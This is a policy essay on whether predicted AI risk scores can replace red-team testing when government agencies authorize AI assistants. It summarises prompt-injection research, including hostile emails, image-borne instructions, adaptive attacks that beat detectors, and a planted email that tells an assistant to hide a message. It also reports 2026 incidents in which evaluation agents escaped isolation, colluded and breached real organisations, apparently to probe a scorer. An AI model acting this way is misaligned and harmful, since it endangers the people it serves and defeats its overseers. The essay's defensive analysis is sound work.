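An assessor must name a weakness and give it a CVSS base score before she can calculate an AIVSS score. If she enters 6.5 for hostile email, she has assumed that the assistant can be made to obey such an email, and the formula will produce a score whether or not that is true. The learned predictors have the same limitation because they work from CVEs, which are flaws that somebody has already reported. CORTEX also starts from a named group of vulnerabilities. Its incident counts show that prompt injection has caused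 trouble somewhere, but they don't show whether this assistant is vulnerable to it.

The rules of Huang and colleagues come closer to looking for weaknesses, because the program goes through a list of attack techniques and rates each one from the safeguards in evidence, without needing anyone to report a flaw first. A rating of 3 means that a core safeguard is missing from the record, though the underlying model might ignore hidden instructions anyway. When the required safeguards are present and score well, the rating is 0, but one strangely worded email might still get past them all. Under NIST's distinction between a deficiency and a vulnerability, the program can find deficiencies but cannot check whether an attacker can exploit them.

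Extrapolation from attack results is the only one of these methods that estimates whether the assistant obeys hostile email. Results from similar systems give the agency a probability whose reliability depends on how similar those systems are to the assistant. A small test of the assistant itself gives an upper limit or a forecast based on its replies. Both approaches require someone to have sent hostile emails to a working assistant and recorded what it did.

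## The case for letting predicted scores replace red-team tests

Sending hostile emails to a working assistant takes money, time and people who know how to write them. If the benefits agency can't find such people soon, it may keep the assistant out of service, or approve it with no evidence about attacks. A supporter of substitution can therefore argue that a predicted score doesn't have to be as accurate as a red-team test, provided that scoring every system leads to better decisions overall than testing the few that testers have time for.

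Anyone defending full replacement has to build the case from works that don't argue for it. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), documents how slow authorization is but asks for more red teaming. Huang and colleagues offer their rule-based levels to support audits and project comparisons. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a score that would itself grant permission to operate, but he includes red-team findings in the evidence for that score.

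### Delay, cost and scarce testers

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for data on how long an ATO takes and found no benchmark. Her best figure comes from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which the process took up to 36 months. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff, and at least one defence programme faced a backlog of more than a year.

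Delaying authorization also does harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who came to believe that software problems had cost civilian lives while critical fixes waited for an ATO. At the benefits agency, the harm would be more ordinary, with claimants waiting longer for the agency to process a change of address.

Demand for assessment is also growing faster than the supply of people who can do it. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO has also described a persistent federal shortage of cyber and IT professionals. FedTech (2025) reported that CISA had terminated a red-team contract. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that, after large cuts in 2025, the remaining staff at the Pentagon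 office that oversees weapons testing had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. None of these sources counts the people who can red-team an AI system, so the size of that shortage can only be inferred.

Official prices for AI red teaming are also hard to find, so this section uses prices for conventional security testing instead. CDWG's *RFP 4350*, a supplier's price list for the state of Mississippi, lists a penetration test of one application at $21,200 and advanced penetration testing at $38,300 to $200,000. TrustedSec, which sells red-team assessments, puts a typical one at $40,000 to $80,000 for a company of 100 to 1,000 employees, and advanced ones at $100,000 or more. Tests of AI systems need extra repetition because a prompt that succeeds one day can fail the next, so Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* advises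 testers to run each prompt several times. It adds that the infrastructure around a model often goes untested because of cost.

These prices can exceed the loss that a test might prevent. In the invented example used earlier, three payments a year were still diverted when a caseworker confirmed every change of bank account. If a monthly benefit is $1,500, the annual loss is $4,500, about a fifth of the price of the cheapest test above. An official who considered only the money would have some reason to accept a predicted score and skip the test.

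But that official would rely on figures the agency can learn only from a test. If the assistant obeyed 150 emails in every 1,000 and nobody checked its work, the annual loss would be $450,000.

Testing also probably does not cause much of the delay. Carroll finds that a programme seeking its first ATO spends a disproportionate share of the time on the first half of the process, which includes finding an official with the right authority, getting access to document portals and learning what the official wants to see. In her hypothetical case, a programme to field a swarm of AI-enabled drones, the assessor has one or two weeks for the review and finishes about a month after it begins. The package then waits for months in the official's queue. Since NIST's baseline does not require anyone to attack a moderate-impact system, many slow authorizations probably involve no red-team test that a score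 could replace.

Testing may be getting faster too. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) says that testers spend weeks assembling attacks by hand, and that an AI agent which takes instructions in plain English cuts this to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, which makes the tool, so this is a vendor's claim about its own product. In their case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout model and succeeded in about 85 per cent of attempts without any code written by a person. A deployed application with a mail filter and a case database would take longer to set up than the model they tested. Still, the argument from scarcity weakens as testing takes less work. Carroll wants agencies to budget for automated red teams partly because skilled people are scarce.

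There is also an option between relying on a score and having no assessment. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, includes a decision called Restrict, which permits operation within explicit limits on scope, exposure, duration or population while the evidence is incomplete. The benefits agency could let the assistant read emails and draft replies at one office for three months, with no power to change a case, while it waits for testers. Claimants would get some of the assistant's benefit without the agency having to treat a prediction as a test result.

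A more drastic remedy would drop the score too. Carroll describes a recommendation from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, to skip compliance work before authorization and make vendors pay if something goes wrong. She thinks this is too risky for military and intelligence systems, because a financial penalty can't undo a leak of sensitive data from a system that nobody assessed.

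### The same answer from every assessor

Huang and colleagues complain that assessors using narrative checklists can read the same files differently, which makes the outcome hard to defend in a procurement or regulatory review. Their fixed rules remove part of that disagreement, whereas red-team results are less consistent. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that an attack success rate is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible for an audit. A vendor whose product fails might reasonably object that a rival faced weaker testers.

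If every authorizing official used the same rules and thresholds, programmes might also gain less by shopping for a lenient one. Carroll reports that programmes look for any official willing to take them on, and that the lack of a central directory pushes them towards officials who seem to demand less documentation or apply less stringent risk assessments.

This is a real advantage for fairness and record-keeping, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. A rule that gave every email assistant a 5.7 would be perfectly reproducible but useless. *R-BED* makes a similar point about its own authorization rules, which "check a record, not the world". A system can satisfy all of them and still be unsafe if the tests behind the record were poor. *R-BED* therefore requires a review of the evaluation method before anyone relies on the results for a decision. A severity score needs at least as much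 scrutiny, because the record behind it may include no attempted attacks at all.

Testers can meet much of the demand for an audit trail anyway. If they keep the exact emails, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, an auditor can check what they did even when a second run gives a slightly different rate. Red-team results have deeper measurement faults, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects the views of critics who consider the practice inherently limited. But those faults don't make predicted scores accurate. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which is critical of current practice, recommends extending red teaming to realistic interactions between people and the system, and pairing it with a wider programme of testing and evaluation.

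### Recomputing a score after every change

A red-team report describes the assistant only as it was on the day of the test. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, made the same complaint about authorization in general, calling it "a snapshot in time" (quoted in Carroll). Officials tend to revisit a system only when its authorization expires, after one to three years. In the meantime, a programme with an update can install it without permission and ask forgiveness afterwards, or hold it for months while users go without the fix.

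A program that reads configuration files could recompute a severity score whenever the agency's engineers changed something, at almost no cost. Running a new red-team test after each of four model updates a year would cost the agency $84,800, at the Mississippi price of $21,200 per test. The argument for scores looks strong here because *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* also concludes that one round of red teaming is not enough, especially when the application is structurally revised.

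A recomputed score changes only if one of its inputs does, so it can miss a change in the model's behavior. Suppose the vendor replaces the model and the agency changes nothing else. The assistant still has the same permissions, mail filter and degree of autonomy, so an assessor who again rated its safeguards as partial would give it the same AIVSS score of 7.1. Even if the new model followed the instructions in ten times as many hostile emails as the old one, the newly computed score would still be 7.1.

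Recomputation works much better for changes that leave a trace in the files. If someone turns off logging or gives the assistant's account a new permission, an automatically recomputed score could alert the official the same day, long before any tester came back. For a new model, the agency could save the hostile emails from its first test and run them again automatically. The old emails will miss some new weaknesses, but they test the model now in service. Carroll proposes a similar remedy for ageing assessments, automated red teams that keep attacking a system throughout its life.

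### Evidence that officials already accept

Authorizing officials have never insisted on testing everything themselves. Carroll notes that an application designed for a government-authorized platform can inherit more than 80 per cent of its required controls from that platform. Assessment methods range from physical audits to paper-only reviews and verbal authorization over the telephone. An official who accepts a data centre's locks because of someone else's report seems to have no principled objection to documentary evidence, so a supporter of scores can ask why hostile email should be treated differently.

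One answer is that an inherited control has usually been assessed directly, whereas a predicted score for hostile email is not backed by a direct assessment. For example, the platform's assessors examined the same firewall that sits in front of the assistant. The programme also remains responsible for the controls specific to its own application, which make up most of the defence against hostile email.

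Carroll describes much of the current practice as a failure. Officials often lack technical familiarity with the systems in their queue, so they accept complete, familiar paperwork as a substitute for rigour and more readily approve a package that looks right, whatever the system's actual security. She calls the result compliance theatre. Officials could easily come to treat a score given to one decimal place the same way.

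Her own proposal for reusing evidence would rely more on existing documents, but it would also add red-team testing rather than replace it. For defined classes of military and intelligence systems that meet standard critical controls, one official's authorization would give immediate rights to field the system across the services. She would make this depend on continuous automated red teaming and exclude high-risk systems such as nuclear command and control.

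### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

Saparning's AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) would give a score legal force. He argues that NIST's AI risk framework, the EU's AI Act, technical standards and audits all describe a system, but regulators and insurers need to know whether it is allowed to operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. He wants AI deployments to have an equivalent of aircraft airworthiness certificates.

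The score has five dimensions, each rated from 0 to 100 with a confidence interval, a range showing how uncertain the estimate is. The table's last column gives invented scores for the benefits assistant.

| Dimension | Saparning's definition, in brief | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Expected probability and severity of harm | 82 |
| Alignment | How far behaviour conforms to human goals, professional norms and regulation | 75 |
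| Externality | Size of effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs | 71 |
| Control | Reliability of human override, shutdown and containment | 64 |
| Auditability | Completeness of logs and of records showing where data came from | 90 |

A policy for each jurisdiction and field of use sets the thresholds and lists the evidence an applicant must supply. The ADAS software first checks for this evidence and, if any is missing, denies authorization or refers the case to a person. Otherwise, it scores the five dimensions. Under the default rule for high-risk uses, it approves the deployment only if every dimension reaches its threshold. With all thresholds at 70, the assistant would fail because it scored 64 for control, however good its logs were. Where human safety, critical infrastructure or national security is at stake, the lower end of each confidence interval must also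 reach the threshold, so an externality score of 71 ± 4 would fail too.

Saparning allows other policies to use different rules, such as a weighted average for low-risk administrative deployments. With equal weights, the same five scores average 76.4, which would pass. An agency could therefore turn a refusal into an approval by persuading the regulator that its assistant is low-risk and administrative.

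A successful applicant receives a digitally signed certificate that states the permitted scope, any conditions and an expiry date. It also contains a cryptographic hash of the evidence file, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The issuer can revoke the certificate after an incident or when the system changes beyond its approved scope. Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme first, from 2026 to 2027, by refusing to cover uncertified systems, and expects legislators to adopt it later.

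Saparning defines risk and externality as amounts of harm, but his rule requires both scores to be high. Taken literally, the rule would reject an assistant that poses too little harm. He presumably intends the scores to rise as harm falls, though he never says so. He also gives no formula for turning evidence into a number, so two assessors with the same file would have no agreed way to arrive at the control score of 64.

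He also offers no empirical validation. He scores no actual system and doesn't compare scores with attack results or later incidents. He supports ADAS with analogies to aviation, medicine and finance, along with tables that match legal duties to the five dimensions. The hash can prove that nobody changed a document after filing it, but not that the document was accurate. Saparning expects applicants to cheat, and warns that firms will optimise a system to pass a test instead of making it safe. To guard against this, he would require a pass on several dimensions at once, tie every score to evidence and let regulators tighten the thresholds.

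ADAS therefore offers little support for replacing red-team tests. Saparning includes red-team findings in the typical evidence file and wants empirical evaluation reports to support any claim about robustness. A regulator could write a policy that omitted the red-team findings, but Saparning doesn't recommend doing so. A federal agency with a certificate in the package would still need its own official's signature.

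### The danger of running the tests

Using predicted scores instead of red-team tests avoids the risk that a test attack will damage a working system. Events in 2026 made that risk easier to take seriously. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during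 cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

A supporter of scores can fairly ask how a benefits agency's contractor would contain an attack when two leading laboratories failed to. But the laboratories' incidents are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they occurred in evaluations of how well a model could hack, not in red-team tests of deployed applications. The models were the attackers, and they escaped the environment meant to hold them. In a test of the benefits assistant, the assistant is the target. The tester sends it an email and watches whether it misuses the powers it already has to read mail and change cases.

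The agency can limit the damage further by testing a copy of the assistant connected to a database of invented claimants. The results will apply to the real assistant only if the copy has the same model, filter, instructions and permissions. Testing the caseworker is harder because she may behave differently if she knows that the cases are false. The agency could avoid this by planting a few false cases in her ordinary queue and blocking the payments.

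Some of the danger returns if the agency uses a capable AI agent to carry out the attacks, as Dheekonda and colleagues and Carroll propose. Carroll acknowledges that such red teams need guardrails to keep them from turning against the systems they are testing. The cheapest way to address the shortage of testers is therefore also the most exposed to the kind of failure seen in 2026. For hostile email, the agency can avoid most of that exposure by giving the AI agent no network access and having it only write the emails, which a separate program then delivers to the copy.

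## The case for requiring red-team tests

A contained test of the benefits assistant needs only a copy of it, a database of invented claimants and somebody to write hostile emails. People who want red-team results in every authorization package see little reason to accept a prediction when such a test is possible. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommends such a rule in its comment to NIST, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The rule would require federal agencies to test AI agents for prompt injection and related attacks before the first authorization, and again after significant model updates and configuration changes.

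FDD doesn't compare testing with predicted scores. Most of the evidence for preferring tests comes from people who attack AI systems professionally, and some of it is also evidence against relying on a weak test.

### Weaknesses that no document shows

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one operation against a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they put the malicious instructions in an image.

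An accurate description of that product would have listed the two kinds of input and mentioned that the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but readers could not have inferred that the refusals were much less reliable for images. The benefits agency would face the same uncertainty if it let the assistant open attachments, because claimants send scanned letters and photographs of documents. An assessor could include the new type of input in a severity score but would have to guess how the model treats instructions inside a scan.

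Predictions from documents can also be too pessimistic. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then also tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The refusals carried over to those languages surprisingly well. An assessor who knew only about the English training would probably have marked the other languages as a weakness.

The team found other problems that a document review could have caught. One application processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media tool, that had a flaw that could give attackers access to internal resources. An inventory of software components might have revealed this without any attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies but don't count how many of their findings a careful document review would have missed. The image case shows that some AI weaknesses appear in no document, but the claim that there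 are many such weaknesses rests on practitioners' experience.

FDD itself gives a reason for reading documents. It claims that most failures of AI agents are "authority failures", in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. FDD offers no count to support this, but if it is right, an assessor could find many of the problems by reading the assistant's list of permissions.

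Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and advise assuming that a language model will produce arbitrary output if it receives untrusted input. An assessor who took this advice literally would assume that the assistant obeys hostile email, so she wouldn't need to test whether it does. She would look at what the assistant could do next. If the agency then removed its permission to change bank accounts, she could confirm the removal with an ordinary test of the database account, and no email could divert a payment through the assistant.

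That approach works only if the agency can give up the permission. If it wants the assistant to keep changing bank accounts, the worst-case assumption is that the assistant obeys all 2,000 hostile emails in the earlier example. A caseworker who catches nine in ten wrong changes would still let through 200, compared with three if the assistant obeys 1.5 per cent of the emails. No sensible official would accept 200 diverted payments a year. To approve the assistant with that permission, the official needs evidence that it obeys far fewer hostile emails, which the list of permissions doesn't provide.

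### Safeguards that fail when attackers adapt

An assessor who rates the assistant's mail filter without testing it may have little evidence except the developer's own test results. Developers often produce these results by running a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and try again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's rules. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks were automated searches that used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, and others came from a competition with more than 500 human participants. The defences' original developers had mostly reported attack success rates near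 zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

Later studies also found that defences weakened sharply under adaptive attacks, with some exceptions. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which covers defences for web-browsing agents, adapting the attack raised its success rate most where the ordinary attack had seldom worked. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a better result for Progent, which restricts an agent's actions from outside the model.

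| Safeguard | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text for the model | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| SnapGuard, on one of two types of web agent | 15.9% | 80.6% | *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* |
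| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* |

The percentages are attack success rates on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the safeguards. An assessor who saw only the standard results would have thought well of all four.

The agency's mail filter is most like a detector, a program that tries to recognise an attack before the model acts on it. Nasr and colleagues beat three of the four detectors they tested more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector blocked 94.5 per cent of the original attack pages, a result that would look strong in an authorization package. The researchers then gave an adaptive attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker succeeded on 93.6 per cent of the tasks without the detector and 84.2 per cent with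 it.

They also counted 194 successful attacks in which the protected agent changed something it shouldn't have, and in 182 of these it also completed the user's legitimate task. If the benefits assistant behaved like this, it might correctly file a claimant's missing document but also change a stranger's bank account, and staff who checked only the filing would notice nothing wrong.

### Public competitions and stronger attackers

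Much of the evidence on agents comes from competitions run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 60,000 succeeded, and every model repeatedly violated its rules. Attacks that, like the hostile email, reach the agent hidden in outside material such as documents or logs succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent.

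*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest devoted to hidden attacks, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

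The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was little sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

These rates probably overstate the danger from a single email to a deployed system. The participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a thief writing to the benefits agency would have to guess both. Participants also spread their effort unevenly across models and scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind and warn against using them to measure the security of real deployments.

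Models have improved since then. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from the Gray Swan contest worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, tested whether these low rates meant that developers had solved the problem. They assigned 16 AI agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts between them.

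The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 66 scenarios, while none of the other six models withstood it in more than 10. In another comparison, which limited attackers to 150 attempts per scenario, attacking agents running on Gemini 4 Argon broke the same model in 13 scenarios. Agents running on any of three less capable Gemini models never broke it, so a tester using only one of those weaker attackers would have reported no failures.

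Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's protections outside the model, and their attackers aimed at harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse than theft. Their results therefore measure the model's own resistance, not a complete product's. In a smaller experiment on an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, they left the outside protections on. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing public attack succeeded in 2.

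### Safeguards outside the model

A supporter of predicted scores can reply that the worst failures involve safeguards that depend on a model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reply with results from more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine configurations in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

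The Progent result supports the same conclusion, although *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls the contrast with other defences "suggestive, not conclusive", because it comes from one handwritten type of attack. A cautious scoring system could give credit for limits enforced in code and none for the model's own judgement. The benefits agency could write such a limit itself by having its software block changes to any case except the sender's own, if it could reliably verify who sent the email.

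This would be a better scoring system than one that gave credit for every safeguard on the list. But confidence in code-based limits comes from studies in which researchers attacked them, and some limits are harder to enforce than others. Known secrets are easier for a filter to detect than a fraudulent change of bank account, since the fraudulent request may look exactly like a genuine one. The agency would still have to find out whether its own limit worked.

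The same studies also weaken the case for a rule that requires only "a red-team test". An agency could satisfy that rule with a list of old attacks or a weak automated attacker, and its official might then be as falsely reassured as one who relied on a score. Nasr and colleagues point out that even when a good evaluation fails to break a defence, it doesn't prove that the defence is robust. The evidence therefore favours requiring testers who know the safeguards and can adapt to them.

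### A score that needs the missing test

OWASP partly applies this lesson in AIVSS, which allows the full score reduction for safeguards only after someone has validated them under realistic conditions. The benefits assistant scores 7.1 (High) without that validation and 5.7 (Medium) with it.

Suppose the authorizing official will approve the assistant on a Medium score without asking for red-team results. To reach the Medium score of 5.7, the agency must first validate the mail filter and the model's instructions under realistic attack. In practice, somebody has to send hostile emails to the assistant and see what it does, so the agency would still need a red-team test to get the score.

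Researchers who score a system without testing it can avoid the circularity by giving no credit for safeguards. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) does this in a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments made by AI agents. It uses an earlier version of AIVSS and describes the resulting scores as inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls in a particular deployment. Such scores are a sensible way to compare threats to a protocol, but an authorizing official has to judge residual risk, the risk that remains with those controls in place.

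Other scoring methods avoid this circularity by accepting documents as proof. Under the rule-based method described earlier, an assessor can rate a control highly if the required files exist and meet the rubric. The agency can then get credit for a safeguard without testing it, but the safeguard may be like those in the table above, which looked strong until someone attacked them properly. Anyone designing an approval score that credits safeguards must therefore either require test evidence or trust the safeguards without it. A score that gives safeguards no credit can still justify refusing or restricting a system, and an untested system with few powers may still score low enough to pass.

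The agency might try to meet the validation requirement with the vendor's red-team tests of the same mail filter at another agency. NIST encourages agencies to reuse assessment results, which is reasonable for a component that behaves the same way everywhere. Reuse is riskier for a language model, because the same model can be much easier to attack in one role than in another. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time when the model called software tools and 16.2 per cent when it operated a computer through the screen. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 0.6 and 1.1 per cent.

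Validation on another assistant would be convincing if that assistant had the same model version, instructions, filter and permissions, and the tests were recent. The agencies would then be running copies of one system, much as in NIST's type authorization. That could spare dozens of agencies from testing the same product, though one of them, or the vendor, would still have to red-team a copy first.

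### Favourable descriptions

If a score decides whether a system gets approved, its owner has a reason to describe the system as favorably as possible. The AIVSS rubric makes this easy. The assistant scored 1 for autonomy in the earlier calculation, but OWASP sets that factor at 0 if a human is always in the loop. Suppose the agency adds a screen where a caseworker must approve every change. The owner could then enter 0, even if the caseworker clicks through several hundred changes a day without examining them carefully.

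That one entry lowers the assistant's score with partial safeguards from 7.1 to 6.8, which changes its rating from High to Medium. The owner might also describe the assistant's guardrails as strict instead of weak, and its logs as fragmented instead of useless for tracing a decision. Each of these changes takes another half point off the factor sum, and together they lower the score to 6.5. The owner could do all this without lying, and the assistant might still obey as many hostile emails as before.

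The choice of version matters even more. As *Beyond the Mandate* sets it out, version 0.5 of AIVSS averages the CVSS base score and the factor sum before applying the threat multiplier. With the original inputs and no credit for safeguards, the assistant would score

(6.5 + 6.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 6.1,

whereas version 0.8 gives 8.5. An agency that let applicants choose the version would be letting them choose between Medium and High.

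These examples show that an owner could manipulate the score, but not how often owners would. The argument that they would rests mainly on their incentives. There is some evidence of these incentives, since Carroll found that government programmes look for authorizing officials who seem to demand less. Nasr and colleagues describe a related problem in research. Developers often design their defences around known attacks, and defences that merely report near-zero attack success rates on public test sets are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. The developers needn't have been dishonest, since they had improved their results on the commonly used tests without improving as much against other attacks.

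This example counts against fixed red-team tests as much as against questionnaires. A vendor that knows which 300 emails the testers will send can tune its filter to block them, but testers can write new attacks after the vendor has delivered the system. An applicant might also hire lenient testers, though the authorizing official already decides how independent the assessor must be.

Having an outside assessor fill in the AIVSS rubric would help with scores too, because the owner would no longer choose the numbers. Fixing the rubric's version would also prevent anyone from picking a favorable formula. The assessor would still depend on the owner's documents for much of her information. She could read that a caseworker approves every change, but she would have to observe the caseworker or plant some false changes to learn how many are approved by mistake.

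### The official's responsibility for this system

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that the evidence should come from this assistant because the authorizing official is personally accountable for it. If a claimant's benefit went to a thief, good results from similar systems would be a poor explanation for why the official approved this one.

An official's responsibility for a system doesn't by itself show that the system must be red-team tested. The manager of a public building is responsible for its fire doors but relies on the manufacturer's fire tests of samples with the same design, rather than burning the installed doors. Officials who accept a type authorization or inherit controls from a shared platform also rely on evidence gathered elsewhere, and few people would say they are neglecting their responsibility.

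The comparison with fire doors has two limits. An installed door is supposed to match the tested sample, while each agency gives its assistant different instructions, filters and permissions. Attackers, unlike fires, can also try many agencies' assistants and concentrate on the weakest, so the agency they target may be at high risk even if the average failure rate across the class is low.

Attackers can also reuse what they learn. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, where they succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Participants developed one attack template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If many agencies run similar assistants, a single new technique could therefore compromise many of them at once. A year without incidents across the whole class would be little evidence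 of what happens after somebody discovers that technique.

Results from other systems are still useful. An attack that breaks a robust model elsewhere is a good reason to try it on the benefits assistant. Failed attacks are less reassuring, because the next attacker may be more capable or the next assistant may be set up differently. An official who is answerable for a system must be able to explain why evidence from elsewhere applies to it. That is easy for an identical copy, but the benefits agency would struggle to do it for an assistant with its own instructions, its own filter and the unusual power to change bank accounts, so testing the assistant directly would be simpler.

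A strict requirement might amount to a ban for agencies without skilled testers. FDD proposes a national testing capability under NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with the Department of Energy's laboratories as partners, to share testing resources with agencies that lack their own. Until something like that exists, requiring the same adaptive test for every assistant would occupy scarce testers with some that can only read public web pages and draft replies for staff, while the benefits agency waited to have its own tested.

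## The case for using scores to decide how much to test

An agency with several AI systems and one team of testers has to decide which system to test first. Tiered testing is a middle position between replacing red-team tests and requiring them for every system. It uses predicted scores to decide which systems the testers attack first, how much effort they spend on each, and how soon they retest it. The agency also includes the score in the authorization package and labels it as a prediction.

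US regulators already choose some audit targets by risk. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how third parties could audit AI, lists a Food and Drug Administration audit programme for medical devices as risk-based, while the Federal Communications Commission's checks on certified telecommunications equipment are random.

The benefits agency might plan its testing as follows. The AIVSS scores are invented, and they include no reduction for safeguards because nobody has yet validated the safeguards.

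| System | Score | Test before approval | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that can change bank accounts | 8.5 (High) | Skilled testers adapt their attacks to its safeguards | The same again after each new model |
| Assistant that reads cases and drafts letters | 6.1 (Medium) | Automated attacks | Saved attacks after each new model |
| Assistant that summarises public web pages | 3.6 (Low) | None | A full test if chosen at random |

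Under tiered testing, the official would still accept a score in place of a red-team result for most systems in the bottom row. To defend this, a supporter has to show that the agency can tolerate mistakes about untested systems and would find out if the scores were wrong.

Four recent proposals supply parts of such a scheme. Three are working software, and one exists only on paper. None of their authors reports having used them to decide how much to test before a real authorization.

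### From a score to an action

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that monitors AI agents in operation and scores suspicious events with AIVSS. A decision tree then uses the score to choose a response. The tree follows SSVC, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that sorts weaknesses by what an organisation should do about them.

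In one example, a high-risk agent misuses a tool. The event scores 8.7, so the platform isolates the agent, revokes its credentials and opens a top-priority incident. In another, an anomaly in the software supply chain scores 5.0, and the platform only tracks it, patches it and notifies the owner.

The two examples have almost the same CVSS base scores, 9.4 and 9.3. The responses differ because the platform uses the averaging formula of AIVSS version 0.5, and the agent's risk factors add up to 8.5 in the first example but only 1.0 in the second. Version 0.8 would give 9.9 and 9.4 before any reduction for safeguards, both Critical. An agency that had tied its testing tiers to the older scores would have to redraw them, or nearly everything would fall in the top tier.

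AAGATE also gives every high-risk agent a separate monitor that re-evaluates the agent's actions and can have the agent's network access cut off. Huang, Lambros and colleagues call this continuous red teaming. Most of what they describe is closer to supervision, because the monitor mainly checks what the agent plans to do, whereas a red-team tester tries to provoke the agent into doing something harmful.

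They have released a prototype and show screenshots of it, but report no measurements of whether it chose the right responses or stopped any attacks. The benefits agency could adapt the decision tree for use before approval. The questions might be whether strangers can send text to the system, whether it can change records, and whether anyone has attacked the current version. Each branch would end with how much testing to do.

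### Labelling what nobody has tested

An official reading a thick authorization package could easily mistake a predicted score of 7.1 for a tester's measurement. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes six grades of evidence for company boards deciding on an AI strategy. The same grades would suit an authorization package. The claims in the table are invented.

| Grade | Claim about the assistant | Janssen's advice, in brief |
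|---|---|---|
| Tested | Its database account can't delete a case, because the assessor tried | A stronger basis for approval |
| Documented | The mail filter is on, according to the current settings | Defensible unless contradicted |
| Inferred | Few hostile emails would succeed, judging by similar assistants | Add an explicit note of uncertainty |
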